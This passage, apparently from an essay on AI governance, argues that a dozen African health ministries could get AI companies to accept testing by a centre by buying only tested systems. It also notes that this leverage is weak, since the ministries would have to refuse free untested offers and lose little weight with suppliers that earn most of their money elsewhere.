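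African governments might obtain that consent as customers. If a dozen health ministries agreed to buy only systems that the centre had tested, a company that wanted their business would have a reason to let the centre test its systems and to fix any problems it found. The ministries could do this without a treaty. But they would have to keep to the agreement even when a supplier offered one of them an untested system for free, and losing their business would matter little to a company that earns almost all of its money elsewhere.
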